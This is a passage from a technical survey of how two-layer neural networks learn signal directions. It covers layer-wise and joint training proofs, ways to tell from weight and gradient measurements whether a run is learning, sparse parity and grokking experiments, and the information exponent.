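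With several signal directions, the second layer also has to combine neurons that point in different directions within the signal space. For example, z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)², so neurons along the two diagonals can produce the product. The second layer could not do this if all the first-layer neurons pointed along one direction.

The difficulty of fitting the second layer hardly depends on d, because each neuron's output is now nearly a function of the k numbers Ux. For example, a polynomial of degree 4 has 35 coefficients in 3 variables but about 42 billion in 1,000 variables.

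### What weakly learned directions cost

The dimension comes back indirectly, through the directions that the first stage learned weakly. Suppose there are two signal directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 1/2 in the label-weighted covariance matrix, and the first stage runs for three steps. A neuron that would have pointed along (v₁, v₂) now points along (v₁, v₂/8). The square of its projection is

v₁²z₁² + ¼·v₁v₂·z₁z₂ + v₂²z₂²/64.

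The term in z₂² is 64 times smaller than it would have been, so the second-layer weights must be about 64 times larger to reproduce it. These larger weights also multiply every error in the fit by about 64.

For a target of degree p this factor is κ^(pT), and the error bound of Zhang and colleagues contains its square. In full, if the loss has a bounded derivative and the activation can reproduce powers of z with bounded weights, the test loss is at most of order

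κ^(2pT) · (log d)^(2p+1) · (1/√m + 1/√n).

The error depends on the width m in the same way as on the sample size n, because a finite set of random neurons approximates the ideal infinite sum with an error of about 1/√m. In the example, κ^(2pT) is 4,096. Offsetting this factor by increasing n alone takes about 17 million (4,096²) times as many examples.

The width that Zhang and colleagues require is constant up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d, but those factors are enormous at realistic sizes. With p = 2, κ = 2 and d = 10,000, their corollary requires about 10³⁴ neurons, while their experiment with the same p and κ used four. The proof has to work for any polynomial of the given degree and bounds every error by its worst case, so the formula gives no guidance on what width to use in practice.

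Layer-wise training can also waste data. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026), which trains layers one after another, lists this as a limitation and argues that joint training is probably better. If the lower layers exist only to provide features, there is little point in using data to improve them slightly. Joint training lets the upper layers use a feature as soon as it is good enough.

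### Glasgow's theorem for joint training

Glasgow proved in 2023 that ordinary minibatch SGD, updating both layers of a ReLU network at every step, learns XOR on random signs. The network has no biases, its output is the average of its neurons, and the loss is the logistic loss, scaled so that a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 2·log 2 ≈ 1.39. The conditions all involve one large unspecified constant C:

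- each batch contains at least d·(log d)^C fresh examples,
- the width is at least (log d)^C and at most a fixed power of d,
- the step size η is at most 1/(log d)^C,
- every neuron starts in a random direction, and its second-layer weight a has a random sign and the same size as its first-layer length ‖w‖.

Within C·(log d)/η steps, the average loss on new inputs then falls to a value that tends to zero as d grows. A misclassified input has a loss of at least 1.39, so the error rate also tends to zero.

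The paper's main statement divides the starting length by √m, but the appendix version does not. The main statement also puts the chance of failure below every power of 1/d, while the appendix lemma for the first phase allows 1/(log d)^C. This second difference matters more because 1/(log d)^C shrinks very slowly as d grows.

The proof divides training into two phases. In phase one, the output is so small that each neuron evolves almost independently, and its useful component, the part along the diagonal that matches the sign of a, grows exponentially for about (log d)/η steps. The exact growth law fails near the end of the phase, so Glasgow uses cruder bounds for the last stretch, which takes on the order of (log log d)/η steps. The squared useful component of a well-started neuron grows by a factor of at least 1 + η/20 per step, and that of every neuron stays below a cap that grows by a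 factor of 1 + 4η per step.

When phase one ends, each of the four clusters has its own group of at least a tenth of the neurons. In each group, the useful components point toward the cluster and are longer than at the start by a power of log d. The noise and harmful components, averaged over the whole network, are still about as long as at the start. The sign of a and the direction along the diagonal divide the neurons into rough quarters. Only 40% of each quarter has to succeed, so up to 60% of all neurons may have learned nothing.

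*Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) describes this phase as part of a more general pattern, in which the neurons of a network with small initial weights first turn toward a few special directions and only later grow. XOR has four such directions, one per cluster. The paper's theorem covers gradient flow on a finite dataset, so it does not yet apply to the average loss over all inputs. The paper credits Glasgow with the harder step of controlling SGD with a limited number of examples.

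### The signal-heavy condition

Phase two has to make the useful components longer without letting the rest catch up. To track this, Glasgow defines a condition that holds at the start of the phase and shows that each step preserves it, up to a slight loss. The margin of a cluster is the label times the network's output at the cluster's centre, with the noise coordinates set to zero. A network is signal-heavy, for a small number ζ and a larger number H, if

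- there is a set of heavy neurons for which e^(6H) times the length of the noise part, plus the length of the harmful component, is at most ζ times the length of the useful component,
- the squared lengths of all other neurons, averaged over the network, come to at most ζ times the smallest margin that the heavy neurons give any cluster,
- the average squared length over the whole network is at most 2H, and no neuron has |a| larger than ‖w‖.

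At the start of phase two, ζ is an inverse power of log d and H is −(log ζ)/20. If ζ were 10⁻⁴, H would be 0.46. A heavy neuron's harmful component would then be at most 1/10,000 as long as its useful component, and its noise part at most about 1/160,000 as long.

Under this condition, the network's output on an input x is nearly the same as its output at the centre of x's cluster. The loss derivative is therefore nearly constant across each cluster, so the loss affects the network's updates through only four numbers, one per cluster. For a cluster with margin γ, the size of the derivative is g = 2/(1 + e^γ), which is 1 at zero margin and falls toward zero as the margin grows.

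Consider a heavy neuron with a > 0 and its useful component along (1, 1). With the label x₁x₂, the four clusters affect it as follows:

- In the cluster at (1, 1), a quarter of the data, the neuron is almost always on. The examples push its weights along (1, 1), a vector of length √2. Their noise coordinates average out, because the neuron is on whatever their signs are.
- In the cluster at (−1, −1) it is almost always off, so these examples have no effect.
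- In the clusters at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) the useful component contributes nothing to w·x, so the harmful component and the noise part decide whether the neuron is on. The label is −1, and the push shrinks whichever of these two parts usually decides.

The last point needs the most care because either part alone could grow for a while. Glasgow proves that a weighted sum of the two squared lengths, with weight e^(6H) on the noise part, does not exceed the allowed level.

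### How the clusters even out

In each step, the length of the useful component grows by about η·(√2/4)·g·|a|, and |a| grows by about η·(√2/4)·g times that length. The factor √2/4 is the cluster's share of the data times the length of its centre. Since |a| and the length of the useful component are nearly equal, both grow exponentially. The cluster's margin depends on their product, so each step multiplies it by about 1 + 0.71·η·g.

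A cluster with a small margin has a larger g, so its margin grows by a larger factor. A neuron that is heavy for one cluster has almost no output at the other three centres, which means that the four margins evolve almost independently. Solving the growth law for two clusters whose margins differ by a factor of ten at the start gives:

| Training time (η × steps) | Weaker margin | Stronger margin | Ratio |
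|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 |

With η = 0.1, the last row is 200 steps into phase two. The gap closes because the stronger cluster's margin grows more slowly once the network classifies that cluster well. After that, both margins grow only logarithmically with training time.

### Why the second layer has to grow too

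The remaining danger is that neurons outside the heavy set grow. Glasgow cannot rule this out, but shows that the squared length of any neuron grows by a factor of at most about 1 + 0.71·η·g per step, with g taken from the weakest cluster. The margin of the weakest cluster grows by the same factor, so the other neurons' share stays nearly constant, and ζ rises by a factor of only 1 + 10ηζH per step.

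This comparison works only because the second layer trains as well. If every |a| stayed fixed at 1, a heavy neuron's useful component would gain a fixed amount per step, and a neuron outside the heavy set could gain up to the same amount. If the heavy neuron started at length 1 and the other at 0.01, and each gained 10, their lengths would be 11 and 10.01, and the ratio between them would fall from 100 to about 1.1. When both layers train, the update to w is proportional to |a|, so a short neuron with a small |a| also grows slowly. Its length increases by at most the same factor as the heavy neuron's, so the ratio stays at least 100.

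For this feedback to work, long neurons must also have large second-layer weights. In ReLU networks this happens almost automatically. Since σ(z) = σ′(z)·z, the inner product of w with its gradient equals the product of a with its gradient. A step therefore changes ‖w‖² and a² by the same amount, apart from a term proportional to η². Glasgow shows that the gap between them grows by at most 4η²a² per step, so the total growth over (log d)/η steps is very small when η is small.

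The proof fails if the second layer is frozen, though training might still succeed. The fixed gain is a worst case for neurons outside the heavy set. A neuron that points in a noise direction receives pushes from all four clusters, two with each label, and these cancel if the four values of g are equal. Glasgow notes that a proof with a frozen second layer would need tight control over the balance between clusters, which the current proof does not have when phase two begins. Layer-wise methods avoid the problem by stopping the first layer's training early.

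### How small the error gets

The final bound on the loss is 4·e^(−γ), where γ is the smallest margin. The proof tracks γ only until it exceeds log log log X, where X is a power of log d, because that is enough to show that the loss tends to zero as d grows. At that point the bound is 4/(log log X). If X were log d, the bound would be about 2 even at d = 10^1000, which is worse than the loss of 1.39 for a network that always outputs 0. The actual power is larger, which lowers the bound, but the paper does not specify it.

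Following the same growth law for longer gives a better result. After training time t the margin is roughly log t, so the loss is of order 1/t. The signal-heavy condition lasts for a time equal to some power of log d, which brings the loss down to about an inverse power of log d. The proof therefore needs d to be exponential in a power of 1/ε to reach a loss of ε. Even if the loss fell as fast as 1/log d, raising d from 10⁴ to 10¹² would only cut it to a third. The rate is slow because the proof can control the noise only for a limited time, and nothing in the argument suggests that a real network would stop improving then.

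Glasgow lists three other restrictions, including a batch size of at least d and inputs that are random signs. Phase one should carry over to Gaussian inputs with more work on the integrals, but phase two has no known extension, because the useful component could grow in the wrong direction when the margins are badly unbalanced. Braun and Imaizumi study joint training on unbounded Gaussian inputs.

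The third restriction is that the result covers only classification, where it is enough for every margin to be large. Regression needs the right value at every input, and aligned neurons may not provide it. On Gaussian inputs, a ReLU network without biases cannot fit x₁² if all its neurons point along ±x₁, which is also why layer-wise methods redraw the biases. The neurons would have to spread out again after finding the signal, and Glasgow's proof does not show that SGD makes them do so.

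### Joint training for regression

*When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, June 2026) proves a regression result for joint training with a much simpler target, the linear label y = u·x on Gaussian inputs. The network has two ReLU neurons and is trained on the squared loss. Two neurons are exactly enough to represent the label, because z = σ(z) − σ(−z). Gradient descent uses the same n examples at every step, and n only has to be at least a constant times d.

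Training has three phases. The neurons first turn toward u and −u while still small, then both layers grow, and finally the weights converge to the exact solution, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per step. This convergence guarantee is much stronger than the one for XOR, where the proved error depends on d.

This fast convergence begins after about (1/η)·log(1/s) steps, for starting weights of scale s and a target vector of length 1. This number does not grow with d because the population push on a neuron at a random start is a·u/2 whatever the neuron's direction, so the signal does not have to grow from an overlap of 1/√d.

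Training can stall at some settings of the weights. For example, the neuron with the positive output weight may grow to 2u while the one with the negative weight also turns toward u, so that the network computes 2σ(u·x) − σ(u·x) = σ(u·x). This output is correct on half of the inputs. On the other half, both neurons are off and the network outputs 0, so the gradient vanishes even though half of the initial loss remains. There are infinitely many such points, and the loss does not curve downward in any direction around them, so the usual argument that gradient descent escapes does not apply. Tinaz and colleagues instead show that a small enough random start leads training away from them.

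Their theorem also fixes the signs of the two output weights at the start, one positive and one negative. Random signs match half the time, and in their experiments at d = 100 training failed whenever they did, since two neurons with positive weights, for example, can never produce a negative output. With four neurons, all the signs match much less often, and training usually succeeds. No single neuron then aligns with ±u, but the neurons with positive output weights add up to u and the others to −u. This result for more than two neurons is experimental and has not been proved.

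### Starting from weights that are not small

All the proofs so far keep the output close to zero while the neurons find the signal. In practice, networks usually start with larger weights, so the neurons interact through their shared output from the first step. Zhou, Xu and colleagues analyse this case in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (September 2026). The target is σ(u₁·x) + … + σ(uₖ·x), with k perpendicular directions and an even activation such as σ(z) = |z|. The network uses the same activation, and its neurons start with length about 1.

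The loss falls in three drops. The network first fits the average label, then finds the space spanned by the k directions, and finally finds the individual directions. These drops occur at times of roughly 1/k, 1 and k, ignoring logarithms.

Signal overtakes noise during the second drop, by a different mechanism from the one at a small start. Let P be the average squared weight per signal coordinate, taken over all neurons, and Q the same quantity per noise coordinate. Once the network has fitted the average label, the total squared length of the weights is almost fixed, and

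- P grows at the relative rate R + 4c·(1 − P),
- Q grows at the relative rate R,

where c is a positive constant that depends on the activation. R is the same in both lines and keeps the total from changing. As P rises, R turns negative and Q falls, so the signal grows by displacing the noise. In the paper's simulation, with d = 100 and k = 20, the total is about 20 after the first drop. Random directions put about 4 of this in the signal space and 16 outside it, and training then moves nearly all of the 16 inside. The ratio Q/P shrinks exponentially, so closing a gap of order d/k takes a time proportional to log d. Weight decay helps by holding P slightly below 1, which keeps the advantage 1 − P from vanishing.

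The theorem holds only under strong conditions. It requires a width of at least d³ and slightly more than d³ examples, and Zhou and colleagues do not regard either as optimal. Their formula sets each neuron's output weight to the square of its length, divided by the length of w inside the activation. This builds in the balance between layers that Glasgow has to prove. The proof also briefly changes the training speed of some neurons. Finally, k must lie between roughly (log d)² and (log d)³, and the exact bounds, taken literally, leave no valid k for any d below about 10^700,000.

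In the simulation, plain gradient descent went through the same three drops with 250 neurons and 50,000 examples, although the theorem would require at least a million of each. Like the result on linear targets, the theorem covers a case where aligned neurons can represent the target exactly. Neither paper covers an unknown link function, which Zhang and colleagues' layer-wise proof handles when the function is a polynomial.

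## Telling from measurements whether the separation is happening

For most of a successful run, the signal grows without visibly changing the loss. On XOR with d = 10,000 and a step size of 0.1, the useful component of a typical neuron grows from 0.01 to 0.1 in the first 59 steps, but still makes up only 1% of the neuron's squared length. A run that learns nothing has almost the same loss curve up to that point, so telling the two apart requires measuring the weights or the gradients.

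### Why the loss stays flat

Barak and colleagues worked out the flat stretch exactly for an idealised network, the disjoint-PolyNet. It splits the input into k equal blocks, takes a weighted sum of each and multiplies the sums. The label is a parity with one signal coordinate in each block. With the correlation loss and very small steps, the noise weights never change. If every weight starts at 1, each signal weight v grows at the rate v^(k−1). For k = 3 this gives v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time t = 1.

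The prediction becomes reliable only when v exceeds the typical size of the noise part of a block's sum, which is about 32 for a block of 1,000 coordinates. With d = 3,000 and k = 3, their error formula gives:

| Time t | Signal weight v | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.00% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.99% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.2% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.2% |

The signal weight grows smoothly throughout the run, but almost all of the drop in error happens in the last tenth. The drop comes even later in the run for larger k. For k = 4 and the same block size, the error stays above 49% for 99.6% of the run.

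Small starting weights can also keep the loss flat while the neurons turn a long way. Halving every weight in a two-layer ReLU network divides its output by four, so the output can be too small to affect the loss. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) describe this exactly in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* for a linear network with vector output, f(x) = UVᵀx. U starts at zero and V at a scale of √ρ, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. The singular directions of UVᵀ turn toward those of the input–output correlation matrix in a time that does not depend on ρ, while the loss stays at its initial value. The singular values start to grow only after a time of order log(1/ρ). By time s·log(1/ρ), the network has learned every singular value above 1/(2s), as far as its width allows.

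With ρ = 10⁻⁸, a singular value of 1 appears at a time of about 9, and one of 0.25 at about 37. Simulations with d = 500 agree with the theory. The theory also shows that the size of the weights can be a poor guide to progress, because their directions may already be right. It applies to linear networks, which cannot learn XOR, and it covers the fit to the training data, not the error on new inputs.

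### Overlap with known directions

In a synthetic problem, the experimenter knows the signal directions and can compute each neuron's overlap with them. The overlap is best plotted on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line. Long before the loss changes noticeably, the experimenter can compare the line's slope with the rate the growth law predicts, which is about 4% per step for XOR with η = 0.1.

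When there are several signal directions, an average score can be high even if the network has missed one. *Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) therefore tracks the weakest direction. It uses the average gradient outer product, the matrix E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ], where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the input directions to which the output is most sensitive. The score is the smallest squared cosine between the space they span and the true signal space, and it is close to 1 only if the network has found every direction.

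### Measurements without known directions

On real data nobody knows the signal directions, but several other measurements are still possible.

**Largest weight movement.** Barak and colleagues track the largest change in any single first-layer weight since the start of training. As long as the neuron stays close to its starting point, each weight follows a random walk with a small drift. On a signal weight, the drift eventually exceeds the random movement. For the typical XOR neuron at d = 10,000, the drift from a push of 0.004 on a signal weight exceeds the largest of the 10,000 random walks after roughly 600,000 examples in total.

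The largest weight movement rose steadily during the plateau, both for a single neuron with a sine activation and for a network of 10 ReLU neurons. Its curve was easy to distinguish from the one for training on pure noise. This comparison is necessary because the largest movement grows in any run. The measure also depends on the coordinate system. If a rotation spreads each signal direction evenly over all 10,000 coordinates, each weight moves only a hundredth as far.

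Measuring weight movement does not work on every task. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tests several known progress measures on the task of classifying whether two integers have the same parity. It reports that weight movement levelled off early in training, and that the earliest warning, from another measure, came only about 50 epochs before the test loss fell.

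**Gaps between gradient coordinates.** When the signal coordinates are known, Barak and colleagues compute the largest average gradient on a signal coordinate minus the largest on a noise coordinate. If this gap Γ is positive, about log(d)/Γ² examples are enough to identify one signal coordinate, where d is the number of input coordinates. For d = 15, they calculated Γ exactly by summing over all 2¹⁵ inputs. With a sine neuron, Γ was positive at the start, though somewhat smaller than for the majority function, and grew during training. Their theory of the Fourier gap covers only the starting weights, so it does not explain this growth.

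An experimenter who doesn't know which coordinates carry the signal can rank the gradient coordinates by size on one large batch, then again on a fresh batch. Signal coordinates stay at the top, while those that rank high by chance change from batch to batch.

**Outliers in the spectrum.** The singular values of a random weight matrix fill a predictable interval called the bulk. For 100 neurons with weight vectors of length about 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the bulk runs from 0.9 to 1.1. A direction shared by many neurons can push a singular value out of the bulk, as with the spike after one large step. The corresponding singular vector then estimates that direction.

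Random matrix theory predicts when an outlier appears in the spectrum. For the XOR neurons with positive second-layer weights, which make up half of the network, and assuming an exact gradient, this happens once their useful components have grown by a factor G with G² > 1 + √(2d/m). With d = 10,000 and η = 0.1, that takes about 35 steps for m = 100, 22 for m = 1,000 and 11 for m = 10,000. A typical neuron's signal part takes 118 steps to match its noise part. The spectrum shows the separation earlier because it combines evidence across neurons.

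Sampling error also produces outliers. Each step adds a multiple of the batch average of y·x to every ReLU neuron's weights, and on XOR this vector is pure noise. With m = 100, B = 10,000 and second-layer weights of ±1, a single step of size 0.1 adds a shared component of strength 0.5, above the 0.32 needed for an outlier. Comparing two runs with different starting weights and different data can distinguish these outliers from ones that carry signal. Signal directions agree between the runs, while directions that come from chance overlap by only about 0.01.

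*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) derives equations for when outliers appear in networks whose updates depend on their random initialization. The predictions match the training of tanh networks with three hidden layers on a single-index target. In wide image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a few outliers also separated from an otherwise unchanged bulk. In an ImageNet classifier and in language models, which have far more possible outputs, training changed the whole bulk, so counting outliers is much less informative for such networks.

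**Refitting the second layer.** The most direct way to check whether the features are useful is to freeze a copy of the first layer, fit a new second layer on top of it, and compare the error with that of the same fit at the start of training. Kumar caps the size of the new weights and normalises each neuron, so the comparison measures the quality of the features, not their scale.

Kumar's proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained on Gaussian inputs with exact gradients, starting from very small weights. The target is a sum of functions resembling z³ − 3z, one for each signal direction. With high probability, while the loss barely changes, the weakest-direction score rises by at least 0.5 and the refit error falls by more than 0.399, on a scale where predicting zero gives an error of 1. The network's own loss later falls below its lowest value during the plateau.

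In one experiment outside the theorem's conditions, the target was a product of the form SiLU(x₁)·x₂, with d = 16 and 32 neurons. By update 200, the average score over 50 starts had risen from 0.028 to 0.986 and the refit error had fallen from 0.829 to 0.455, while the training loss was still close to 1. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so it gives no sample size, and the starting scale it requires can be exponentially small.

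| Measurement | Requires the true directions? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, weakest-direction score | Yes | Only for synthetic problems |
| Gap between signal and noise gradients | Yes, but sorting the coordinates does not | Needs large batches |
| Largest weight movement | No | Needs a noise run for comparison and signal along the axes |
| Outliers in the weight spectrum | No | Chance outliers |
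| Refit of the second layer | No | Needs additional labelled examples |

### Sparse parity in practice

Barak and colleagues ran by far the broadest experiments on the plateau, training about 100 million models in total. They used fresh examples at every step and tested every combination of these settings:

- inputs of 10, 20 and 30 coordinates, with k = 2, 3 and 4,
- batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, in powers of two,
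- uniform, Gaussian and random-sign starting weights,
- the hinge, squared and cross-entropy losses,
- 15 architectures, including ReLU and tᵏ networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons, single neurons with zigzag or sine activations, and PolyNets.

For every combination, at least one of four step sizes led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. This criterion is lenient, but the results show that learning does not depend on one special setup. Transformers also learned the parities, but needed batches of at least 16 and the Adam optimizer.

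Almost all the architectures had a long plateau followed by a sharp drop in error. Plots of individual weights showed that the loss began to fall only once the signal weights were larger than all the noise weights. In networks of 1,000 neurons with the activation tᵏ, however, the error fell steadily from the start.

A random search for the right coordinates would also produce a flat curve followed by a sudden drop. But a memoryless search would have finished about 6,900 of the million repeated runs within the first hundredth of the median time, and none succeeded that early. Convergence times also depend strongly on the starting weights, which is further evidence against a random search.

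For small d, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k. For larger d the exponent increased, which random search would not explain either. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift from their starting point before the right coordinates show up in the gradient.

One of their networks, a ReLU network of width 100, also learned a 3-sparse parity in 50 dimensions with 49% of the labels flipped at random. That much noise shrinks the average gradient by a factor of 50, so detecting the gradient takes about 2,500 times as many examples. The result also rules out Gaussian elimination as the network's method, because Gaussian elimination fails when labels are noisy.

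### Delayed generalisation on small datasets

When training reuses a fixed dataset, the training loss can fall long before the test loss does, a delay known as grokking. Barak and colleagues trained a ReLU network of width 100 with weight decay on datasets much smaller than dᵏ. With enough examples, training and test error fell together. With too few, the network never found the parity. With an intermediate number, it first fitted the training set while its test error stayed at chance, and found the right coordinates much later. More weight decay let the network succeed with fewer examples, but too much stopped it from training.

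The delay before the network generalizes depends on the setup. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports a long test plateau for ordinary SGD on parities with (d, k) = (400, 2), (100, 3) and (50, 4). In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), training and validation accuracy on the (20, 3) parity both reached 99% within 100 steps in all three runs, which used a variant of Adam.

The norm (total length) of the weights may be a better predictor of when the network will generalise than the number of training steps. On sparse parity, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that changing the step size over a fourfold range changed the time to generalisation by about a factor of four, but changed the norm at that moment by only about 3%. Weight decay determined the norm at which the network generalised.

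There is no agreed explanation for the delay. For Gaussian multi-index models, *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that the network first overfits and then finds the hard directions because the training loss curves downward along them. The link between this curvature and the path of gradient descent is still a conjecture. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) concludes from a solvable model that weight decay affects the length of the delay and the final accuracy, but not whether a delay occurs. That model does not have to learn its features, so the conclusion may not carry over to parity.

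Training accuracy distinguishes a network that has memorised its data from one that has not yet learned anything. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, shows this in experiments on parities of half the input bits. For a small transformer on 18 bits, the results were:

| Training examples | Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
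| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the network overfitted and needed more data. In the third, it had not begun to fit the data and needed more training steps. Test accuracy alone would not distinguish these cases. After 10,000 steps, the network with 80,000 examples appeared to have learned nothing, but it reached perfect accuracy by 100,000 steps.

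More varied data slowed the transformer's learning even when Paren kept the number of passes over each example fixed. On 22 bits, it reached 90% training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77% with 240,000, despite taking ten times as many steps. Three-layer fully connected networks improved steadily with more data. They could reliably learn parities on up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. With noisy labels, the fully connected networks tended to memorise the noise, while transformers were more robust.

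Paren suggests that varied data lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of the transformer's gradient but does not measure this ratio. The two architectures also differed in size, step size and regularisation, and all runs used Adam or a variant, so the comparison provides little evidence about plain SGD.

### Diagnosing a failed run

Whether a batch is too small depends on the step size, because the errors average out over many small steps. If it is too small, the weights move as much as in a run on random labels, and the overlap stays near 1/√d.

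If the step size is too small, the signal still grows, but slowly. On XOR at d = 10,000, a step size of 0.01 delays the takeoff to step 1,157, so a run stopped at step 500 looks like a failure. The starting weights matter too. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) calculates, for a linear network, which combinations of step size and variance of the starting weights allow training to succeed.

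After a first drop in the loss, another flat stretch may only mean that the next direction is still growing. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* estimates the wait for a direction with eigenvalue λ at about log(d)/λ. The neurons' overlap with this weaker direction rises during the wait. If layer-wise training has gone on too long, that overlap instead falls relative to the strongest one, and the neurons collapse onto one direction.

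If a network has too few neurons, part of the target has no neuron to learn it. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*, studied a two-layer ReLU network on XOR with four Gaussian clusters. They examined the Hessian of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives) with respect to the second-layer weights. Four eigenvalues, one per cluster, separated from the rest when training found the best classifier, and fewer did when it ended at a worse one. They suggest using the number of separated eigenvalues as a stopping rule, which requires knowing the number of clusters but not their positions.

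Wider networks are much less likely to have this problem. If each neuron falls into one of the four groups with equal probability, four neurons cover all the groups only 9% of the time, while 20 neurons do so about 99% of the time. A network that outputs zero on one cluster has an average logistic loss of at least 0.17, so its loss levels off instead of approaching zero. Retraining from a new initialization can fix this, but retraining from the same initialization on new examples usually will not.

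The table assumes that the target is one that gradient descent can learn in a reasonable time.

| Problem | Loss | Weights and gradients | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch too small | Flat | Overlap stays near 1/√d; weight movement matches a run on random labels; outliers point in different directions in different runs | With a larger batch, the same gradient coordinates come out on top each time |
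| Step size too small | Flat for a long time, then falls | Overlap rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a small slope; outliers appear late | Doubling η roughly doubles the slope |
| Too many first-layer steps | Final error is high after the second layer is fitted | Strongest overlap near 1, weaker ones shrinking; one singular value dominates | Refitting the second layer at an earlier checkpoint gives a lower error |
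| Too few neurons | Stops partway down, at a level that varies between starts | Some directions or clusters have no neuron; fewer outliers than expected | A wider network succeeds from most starts |
| Too few examples | Training loss falls, test loss does not | Refitted features do no better on new data than at the start | More examples close the gap between training and test accuracy |

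## Targets that a few steps cannot learn

In some runs the loss stays flat even though the batch size, step size and width are reasonable. The average gradient at a random start can be so weak that, even without sampling error, the signal takes a power of d steps to emerge instead of log d. For Gaussian inputs and a label that depends on one direction, y = g(u·x), the information exponent distinguishes these targets from targets that a few steps can learn.

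### The information exponent

The definition uses the Hermite polynomials, which begin

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

Suppose z and z′ are standard Gaussians with correlation h. The average of Heⱼ(z)·Heⱼ(z′) is then j!·hʲ, and the average of a product of two different degrees is zero. A neuron's input w·x and the signal u·x are such a pair when w has length 1, and their correlation is the overlap h. If the target has Hermite coefficients cⱼ and the activation has coefficients sⱼ, then

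E[y·σ(w·x)] = c₀s₀ + c₁s₁h + 2c₂s₂h² + 6c₃s₃h³ + 24c₄s₄h⁴ + …

With w held at length 1, the squared loss is a constant minus twice this sum. At d = 10,000, a random start has an overlap h of about 0.01, so each additional power of h makes a term about 100 times smaller. The term with the lowest power therefore controls the start of training. Its degree is the information exponent r, the lowest j ≥ 1 with cⱼ ≠ 0.

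| Information exponent | Examples of g(z) |
|---|---|
| 1 | z, z³, ReLU, sigmoid |
| 2 | z², \|z\|, z⁴ |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 |

Polynomials of the same degree can have different information exponents. For example, z³ equals He₃(z) + 3·He₁(z), so it has a linear part and an exponent of 1. Subtracting 3z removes that part and raises the exponent to 3.

The activation also has to contain the right term with the right sign. If the lowest nonzero product is c₂s₂ and it is negative, h = 0 is a local minimum of the loss, and Ben Arous and colleagues point out that a single neuron will not leave it in polynomial time. If the target is z² − 1 and the neuron is linear, the loss does not depend on h at all. If the loss is −h² + h⁴ plus a constant, the neuron finds the direction but stops at an overlap of 0.71. In a network, random signs on the second-layer weights give about half of the neurons the right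 sign.

### From log d steps to a power of d

While h is small, the overlap follows dh/dt = c·h^(r−1), where t is the step size times the number of steps and c is a positive constant. The solution depends sharply on r:

- For r = 1 the growth rate is constant, so h reaches order 1 after a time of about 1/c.
- For r = 2 the growth is exponential, and a start at 1/√d takes a time of log(d)/(2c).
- For r ≥ 3 the quantity 1/h^(r−2) falls at the constant rate (r−2)c. It starts at d^((r−2)/2), so the time is about d^((r−2)/2)/((r−2)c).

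| r | Time with c = 1 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | ½·log d | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | √d | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | d/2 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

When r = 2, every doubling of the overlap takes the same amount of time, but when r = 4, the first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02, takes three quarters of the total time.

A slightly larger starting overlap still leaves a learning time that grows as a power of d when r ≥ 3. Ben Arous and colleagues consider starting overlaps of d^(−ζ) for any positive ζ, and the time is then of order d^(ζ(r−2)). Adding neurons also helps little. The best of a million neurons starts with about 4.9 times the typical overlap, which shortens the time for r = 4 by a factor of 24, but that time still grows in proportion to d.

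These times assume exact gradients. One-pass SGD also has to shrink its step size to limit the noise, so it needs about d^(r−1) examples in total. For r = 4 and d = 10,000 that is 10¹² examples, too many for any realistic run.

Only the target's lowest term determines how long learning takes to start, so a target with a linear part avoids the long initial delay even if its other terms are hard to learn. *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Gerbelot and Mourrat, 2026) analyzes how learning then proceeds in an infinitely wide network with exact gradients, whose second layer trains 1/ε times faster than the first. All overlaps start at exactly zero, and the linear part of the target makes them nonzero. With all Hermite coefficients equal to 1, the network learns the constant part by a time of about ε·log(1/ε) and the linear part by about ¼·√ε·log(1/ε).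 It begins to learn the quadratic part at times of order ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, these times are roughly 0.0009, 0.02 and 0.1.

Gerbelot and Mourrat show that the target's constant and linear parts continue to affect the training dynamics while the network learns the quadratic part. A small fraction of the neurons grows a lot, and the others rearrange in a way that preserves what the network has already fitted. An earlier heuristic calculation left out these interactions.

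### Staircases and leaps

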